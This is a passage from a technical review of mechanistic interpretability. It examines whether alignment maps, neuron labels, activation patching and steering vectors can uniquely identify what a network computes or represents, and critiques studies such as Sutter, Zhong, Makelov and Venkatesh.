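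A complex map can succeed because each input produces a different activation, so the map can work like a lookup table. It can store the algorithm's variable in the coordinates that the experimenter swaps and everything else about the input in the other coordinates. After a swap, all the coordinates together determine the algorithm's answer. The inverse map then only needs to send them to some activation from which the network produces that answer. The map therefore does most of the computation, leaving the network little more than the last steps.

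Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task of completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave the book to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names recur. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a neural network as the alignment map. The map reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task, so a perfect score doesn't show that a network has learned the algorithm or anything else.

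These maps had partly memorised the names. IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. The theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. So testing on new names is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't settle how complex a map should be.

Restricting the map to linear functions (in these experiments, rotations and reflections) makes the score depend much more on the network. As Pythia-410M trained, the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout. Linear maps can also help locate a computation. In a small network that computed whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal, a linear map made the separate comparisons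 much easier to find in the first two layers than in the third. With a complex map, that difference disappeared.

Independent evidence that the network stores the relevant features linearly would justify the restriction to linear maps. A good fit can't provide that evidence, because the researcher assumed linearity to obtain it. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that a map which follows the model's real performance is closer to the truth, but say they cannot give a formal reason. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

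A simple map does not guarantee a unique explanation either. In their circuit searches, Méloux and colleagues used only thresholds on single neurons, which are simpler than rotations of a whole layer, and still found many interpretations. Restricting the map avoids the problem that almost any explanation fits, but it can still leave several.

### Two ways to add on a circle

A different question is whether small networks trained in separate runs learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. In many of these networks, the embeddings of the numbers lie on circles. Each circle has a whole-number frequency k, and the number a lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59.

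Nanda and colleagues had already found networks that add the two angles, as one does when reading a clock. Adding the angles requires multiplication, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and attention can multiply. Zhong and colleagues found other networks that average the two vectors instead, a method they named the Pizza algorithm.

On a clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 3 from the centre. 7 and 11 also add up to 6 on a clock, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All pairs with the sum 6 therefore have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, and each other sum has its own line. The midpoint of opposite numbers, such as 0 and 6, is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line, so it can't be used to identify their sum.

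The formulas for the score of a candidate answer c show the difference:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, so a Pizza network's output is less certain when a and b are far apart on the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

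To classify networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score of the correct answer varied for reasons other than the distance between a and b. This measure was 0.17 for a typical Pizza network, which had constant attention weights, and 0.85 for a typical Clock network, which had ordinary attention. As attention strength increased between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Among one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain the algorithms these networks used. Attention strength and width varied between these runs, so the differences don't come from the random seed alone.

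Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. They took the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and applied principal component analysis to each group's inputs. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The input to each neuron is approximately

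cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ is a constant for that neuron. The expression contains the factor that was supposed to distinguish Pizza from Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. Architecture still mattered, however. A network without attention that received the two embeddings side by side, not summed, arranged its points on a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four components to describe.

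*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common method in both networks. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the Pizza network, a neuron with frequency 15 that is strongly active at some number is also active about four places away, because 59/15 is about 3.9. The neuron therefore narrows the answer to a regularly spaced set, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further.

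Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs to the neurons, which are nearly identical in the two networks, while Zhong and colleagues compared output scores and gradients, which differ more. Later steps may use similar representations differently, so the shared disc is compatible with the gap between 0.17 and 0.85. Whether the networks run "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail one includes, but they do at the level of combining several frequencies.

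### The same method with different ingredients

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a wider family of tasks, based on mathematical groups, in *A Toy Model of Universality*. A group is a set of operations that can follow one another, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The networks received two operations from a group and had to output the single operation that has the same effect as carrying out both.

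The proposed algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each operation a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is highest when c = ab. Modular addition is a special case in which each frequency is one representation.

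Chughtai and colleagues found two representations in a network trained on reorderings of five objects. One assigns 1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number, and the other assigns each reordering a 4 × 4 matrix. Together, they accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the part of the scores they didn't explain did not increase the loss.

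Networks with different architectures, trained on several groups, all used this method, but they varied with the random seed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the same principles recur while the features and circuits that implement them are somewhat arbitrary. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits would recur in every run.

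The solution is identifiable up to a choice from a known list. Many runs produce a network that adds with a few frequencies, but the particular frequencies, such as 17, vary between runs. The list is known only because mathematicians had already worked out the representations of these groups, and nobody has a comparable list for language.

### Comparing explanations without stating them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether two models share an interpretation, meaning a high-level algorithm for the task, without having to choose one explanation or write the algorithm down. They call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares sets of implementations, so it still applies when one circuit has several interpretations. It requires limits on the allowed maps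 between models and algorithms, because with Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps, every model would implement every algorithm and all interpretations would be equivalent.

Nobody can list every implementation, so the method samples them. For each model, the experimenters change components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the algorithm intact. They then check whether the original's activations are closer to those of this variant than to those of the other model, measuring distance by how well a linear map can predict one set from the other. If the variant is closer every time, the models probably use different algorithms. If it is closer only half the time, activations can't distinguish the other model from a variant. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once in each direction, and if s counts how often the variant was closer, the score is

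congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

This is 0 if the variant is always closer (s = 2n) and 1 if it is closer half the time (s = n).

Sun and Toneva first tested the congruity score on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, four based on sorting and two on counting. They built each into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

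Sun and Toneva then compared pretrained language models on the task with two names. Earlier researchers had found by hand that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for it, while Pythia models of various sizes use a different one. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to a GPT-2 model, and Sun and Toneva couldn't explain why.

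Comparing the two families doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, and either difference could make their activations less alike. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve in the same way. If congruity between them were still low on that task, the score would be measuring other differences between the families.

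Sun and Toneva also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it names a word's part of speech. Average congruity over all tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for full stops and other marks that end a sentence, and for closing brackets and quotation marks, but not for articles or prepositions. They had expected this because such punctuation depends mostly on grammar. Their interpretation is plausible, but nobody knows the true algorithm for either task, so the result can't confirm that the score works here.

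The method also requires a known circuit, since the experimenters need to know which components they can safely change. If a model has many perfect circuits, as the XOR networks did, choosing a different one would give different variants and perhaps a different score. Repeating the language-model comparisons with several circuits for each model would show how much the score depends on this choice. Two other errors are possible under Sun and Toneva's theorems. Variants of one model may differ so much that an unrelated model looks equally close, and models with different algorithms may happen to have similar activations.

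## Interventions and labels: what it takes to say that a neuron or direction stands for a concept

The claim "this neuron represents French text" can mean at least five different things.

| Claim about the neuron | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to French text in a given corpus | Record its activation on French passages from that corpus | Many French passages leave it inactive |
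| It responds only to French text | Collect whatever activates it, from several corpora | It also fires on Spanish words with accents |
| It causes French-related behaviour | Change its activation and watch the next-token probabilities | French words become no more or less likely |
| No other direction does this equally well | Try other directions at the same strength | A different direction has the same effect |
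| A retrained model has a counterpart | Match it against the neurons of a second run | No neuron there fires on French |

A neuron can pass some of these tests and fail others. One neuron might fire on all French text and nothing else, but have output weights so small that it hardly affects the model's predictions. Another might make French words more likely whenever it fires, but fire mostly on English recipes just before the name of a French dish. A neuron that passes the other tests may still have no counterpart in a retrained model, since only 1% to 4% of neurons in the GPT-2 models had a close match in other runs.

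### Labels that depend on the corpus

Researchers often label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) was an early warning about this method. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the final hidden state at the classification token, not MLP neurons.

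The sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the Quora questions asked about the meaning of a song. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each corpus by itself would have suggested a clear but different label for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a direction or a random sample. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random samples. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The study covered only 25 neurons. Random directions may have shown patterns about as often as neurons because the hidden state has no privileged basis. MLP neurons might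 have shown them more often.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the patterns to how BERT arranges sentences. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be near each other and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to it.

Some patterns did carry over between corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs in any single corpus and for 1.9% in all four, compared with about 0.5% expected if the corpora were independent. So some directions keep a meaning across corpora, but a list of top sentences from one corpus can't identify them. To test whether a neuron found in parliamentary debates stands for French, one would at least have to check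 French novels and English debates.

### Error rates of written explanations

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations for about 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it and correlating the predictions with the real activations. Only 0.6% of the neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

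For each explanation, they generated sentences containing words it covers and checked whether the neuron fired. They also collected word sequences on which the neuron fired and checked whether the explanation covered them. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of what its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of what made the neuron fire. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. At these rates, a neuron labelled "French text" would not fire on about a third of French test sentences, and half of what made it fire would not be French.

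The test behind the 50% figure may be somewhat too strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas explanations of this kind describe the strongest activations. Even so, the best-scoring explanations in the collection had large errors.

Huang and colleagues show how the original score, which used five top-activating passages and five random ones per neuron, can miss such errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label says "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about 2001, which is half of what it covers. But if one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does, so the score will almost always be perfect.

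They also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect behaviour. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons carries the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Across several such tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations generally did no better than randomly chosen neurons, except for explanations about numbers. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in any task.

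This is good evidence against using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence that the labels are false, because the experiment tests more than whether a neuron detects what its label describes. For example, "years" accurately describes a neuron that fires equally on every year, but that neuron can't carry the difference between 2000 and 2023.

### Newer labelling methods and the untrained-model control

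Since then, researchers have moved much of this work from neurons to SAE latents and made the scoring cheaper. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe two newer tests from Paulo and colleagues. In detection, a language model is given the explanation and picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain words marked and judges whether those words activate the latent. Both tests require only yes-or-no answers, whereas the older method required predicting a whole pattern of activations. Choi and colleagues lowered the cost further by generating several explanations per neuron and training a small open model on the best ones.

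These methods make it practical to label far more units, and they test explanations on both active and inactive examples. But if the inactive examples are random passages from a mostly English corpus, few will be French. A latent that fires only on "oui" could then be labeled "French text" and still score well, for the same reason that the test with five random passages missed "2001".

Heap and colleagues examined whether a good score shows that training produced the latent. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. One version used the weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings and unembeddings. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings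 with fresh random vectors, so that two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

They labelled 100 latents per SAE with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and scored the labels by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control's scores stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

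The labels on untrained models can be accurate. A random network still receives the same vector each time a word occurs, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is correctly labeled "the French word 'les'", even though the network has learned nothing about French.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in the random versions they stayed tied to one or a few. A latent that is active across many unrelated French words is therefore better evidence of learning than one that detects "les", even if their labels score equally well. Average scores don't show this difference, so a study that reports them should also report the scores for an untrained copy of the model.

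### When patching works through a dormant pathway

Labels describe what activates a neuron or latent. To find out what a direction causes, researchers often replace an activation's component along that direction with the component from another input. If h is the current activation, h′ the activation from the other input and v a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Suppose changing a model's activations along a direction v makes it switch from writing English to writing French. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this effect isn't enough to conclude that v is where the model stores the language.

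Their smallest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and one output. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is zero on every input. Only the third unit carries x to the output.

A patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the first two units together. If the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, the patch changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the network's normal output for an input of 5, although neither unit contributes to the network's normal behaviour. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the unread unit and uses it to activate the dormant unit.

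An MLP has plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, W_out maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream dimensions, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity. Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the task with two names, where the answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream, that later heads read it, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the average effect of patching on the correct name's lead over the other name. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name overtakes it.

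| What they replaced | Fall in the correct name's lead | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the part W_out ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the part the reading heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

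The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when the part that W_out ignores was removed, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. After replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers, Makelov and colleagues still found a direction in it with a stronger effect than the original one. A successful intervention alone therefore doesn't show that training put the concept in the MLP.

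They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of that direction that W_out ignores. They argue that this explains why certain weight edits can change a fact even when made in layers that don't seem to store it.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural differences between activations usually extend into directions that the next weight matrix ignores, so a correct representation spread over many neurons may too. In their view, removing the ignored part can therefore make a good direction fail.

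Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the third unit of the small network, (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues regard as the correct direction. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, while patching the third unit itself raises it to 5.

The calculation leaves the vector at its shortened length, but patching along its line requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the vector gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes the test, but so does the misleading direction. This is because the output depends on only one direction of the hidden space, so the part of either vector that affects the output lies along the same line. The small network therefore can't show that the test separates good directions from bad ones, though the reason differs from the one Wu and colleagues give.

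The two patches differ in that the misleading one gives the second unit a value it never takes. Whether the patched state is natural doesn't separate them, because patching the third unit also produces a state, (1, 0, 5), that no input produces. This comparison assumes that the three units are the right parts to look at. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a rotation of the hidden space would exchange the roles of the two directions, which makes the distinction artificial in their linear example. The distinction is better supported in a real MLP, because the nonlinearity privileges the neurons and the MLP is a separate component from the residual stream.

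Wu and colleagues also object that the direction in the MLP flipped at most 4.2% of predictions, which they count as a failure to find any structure. Success rates in their own studies are often around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely decides an answer alone, and that three components with an effect of this size would flip it. Their case also rests on a separate test, in which replacing the whole MLP activation had no effect in the expected direction. This is hard to explain if the MLP normally passes on the name's position, unless it contains two signals that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that this would happen in every such layer.

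Successfully patching a French direction shows that the direction can control the language. To show that the model normally uses it, one would also patch the whole component and trace which earlier parts write to the direction and which later parts read from it.

Even the successful case doesn't settle whether a direction is unique. Makelov and colleagues found a second direction in the residual stream by calculating which one would shift the later heads' attention most efficiently. It reduced the correct name's lead by 111.5%. Its cosine with the first direction was 0.78, so two directions about 39 degrees apart both passed.

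### Steering vectors and the null space

Steering adds a vector v to a model's activations at a chosen strength, for instance to make its replies more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors would have the same effect as v.

For small changes, the model's output scores are approximately

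o ≈ o₀ + α J v

where o₀ is the output without steering and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each coordinate of the activation. The null space of J contains the vectors v₀ with J v₀ = 0. Adding one of them to v leaves the approximate output unchanged, because J(v + v₀) = J v. If the null space contains any vector except zero, v isn't unique.

The proof is correct for one prompt, but it treats the Jacobian J as fixed, and J depends on the prompt. Suppose the activation has two coordinates. On prompt A, the output depends only on the first coordinate, so J maps (0, 1) to zero. On prompt B, it depends only on the second, so J maps (1, 0) to zero. Each prompt alone leaves infinitely many equivalent vectors, but only the zero vector maps to zero on both. Two vectors are equivalent on a whole set of prompts only if every prompt's Jacobian maps their difference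 to zero, so adding prompts can only shrink the set of such differences or leave it unchanged.

Evidence from GPT-2 small suggests that there is little room to change a steering vector without changing the model's output. Makelov and colleagues checked the components that read the residual stream after layer 8 and found no direction that all of them ignore. The exception is (1, 1, …, 1), which LayerNorm discards, so adding a multiple of it to a steering vector for GPT-2 has no effect on any prompt or at any strength. This exception does not apply to Llama and Qwen, the model families in the steering experiments, because they use RMSNorm, which discards no fixed direction.

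Nonlinearity further weakens the argument. Suppose a later ReLU neuron receives the input −1, and v₀ raises that input by 1 per unit of strength. At strength 0.5 the neuron stays off and v₀ has no effect, but at strength 2 the neuron outputs 1. A vector in the null space can therefore have an effect when the change is large enough, and steering often needs large changes. The argument can still support a claim of near-equivalence, that some differences between vectors matter little over the prompts and strengths in use. Experiments are needed to determine how large those differences can be.

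Venkatesh and Kurapath ran their experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, steering each model at a middle layer towards five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector as the average difference between activations on 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, then compared its effect with the effect of the same vector plus a random perpendicular one. Classifiers scored the replies to 100 new prompts. The scores for the two vectors differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible.

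These perpendicular vectors were random, not taken from the null space. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it will barely affect one particular trait even if it changes many other things. The scores also compare two steered versions, so the difference would be small if neither vector changed the trait much. That may explain the paper's most striking result, in which two sentiment vectors found by different methods, with a cosine of −0.54, led to similar scores.

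Their measurements of the raw output scores are more informative. Here the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector. A vector from the null space would have barely moved the scores, but adding the perpendicular vector moved them 85% to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the outputs less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. But if every direction affected the outputs equally, we would expect a ratio of about 0.71, which is in line with Qwen's. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector of length 1 moves its tip by 1, while replacing it with an unrelated vector of length 1 moves the tip by about √2.

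To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions along which activations vary over 200 prompts, and found about 60 of 4,096 in Llama. But a direction with little variation can still affect later layers. The dormant unit in the small network never varies, yet it has the largest weight on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the low-variation directions are the same as those in the null space.

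The experiments do support the more modest conclusion that many vectors steer equally well if we judge them by one number, such as the share of French words in the replies. For small changes, the average of that number depends on only one direction of a 768-dimensional stream, so the vector can vary freely in the other 767 dimensions. Some of those variations would change the topic or grammar of the replies, so measuring more of the output would rule them out. Anyone who claims that no other direction does as well therefore has to specify the measure and the prompts.

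### Whether uniqueness matters

Researchers disagree about how many of the five claims they need to establish. On a pragmatic view, prediction and control are enough. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* attributes a version of this view to Nanda and colleagues (2025), who propose judging methods by their results on test tasks chosen because success on them would help with an ultimate goal. The best argument for the pragmatic view is that useful methods already work without any proof of uniqueness. Steering vectors can make a model refuse requests, and concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play. By contrast, internal measures of quality can look good on a network with random weights. If two directions detect French equally well on every text that matters, it makes no practical difference which one we use.

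Nobody can test every text that matters. Probes have failed on new kinds of data, and edits to a model's facts have failed on paraphrases. A French detector that relies on accents will pass any test on ordinary French but fail on messages typed without them. *Causality is Key* argues that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out internal explanations that fit the test results but fail elsewhere. That is already a demand for identifiability. A pragmatist can answer that broader testing would also expose the accent detector, without any theory of identifiability. This works when the researcher can anticipate how the new data will differ.

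Others make consistency across runs a minimum requirement, as Song and colleagues do for SAEs, because research can't accumulate if each run needs new labels. But consistent results can still be wrong, for instance if every run learns the same accent detector. Consistency also isn't always necessary. Someone who monitors a single deployed model needs a direction that works in that model, even if retraining wouldn't produce it again. Consistency matters most for claims about what transformers learn in general.

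Under the most demanding position, saying what a neuron or direction stands for requires assumptions under which the data and interventions determine the answer. *Causality is Key* distinguishes three kinds of question, which for the French neuron are whether its activation predicts French, whether changing the activation changes the output language, and whether this particular reply would have been in English had the neuron been off. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half used wording that could suggest a stronger kind of claim than the evidence supported. That count was based on how commonly used verbs, such as "encodes", might be understood, so it doesn't show that half the claims were wrong.

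When a method's assumptions are stated, we can predict where it will fail. *Causality is Key* gives the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts. If the method's assumptions hold, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if they always change together, just as we can't separate "French" from "parliamentary" using French text taken only from parliamentary debates.

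The main objection is that a guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and researchers often can't check these in a language model. *Causality is Key* itself calls guarantees about individual cases exceptionally difficult to obtain. Part of the problem is easier in a neural network than in medicine or economics, because we can rerun the same prompt with the neuron switched off and see whether the reply changes. But this shows only the effect of the neuron. To draw a conclusion about the effect of French, we still have to assume that the neuron represents French and nothing else.

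*Causality is Key* also accepts that different uses need different degrees of uniqueness. It suggests that classifying texts requires recovery only up to an invertible linear map (and a shift), that steering requires recovering the right group of dimensions for a concept, and that editing a single piece of knowledge requires recovering individual coordinates. On this proposal, detecting French text requires a much weaker form of uniqueness than editing one fact about France. The paper leaves to future experiments whether weaker guarantees would be enough for reliable steering or editing.
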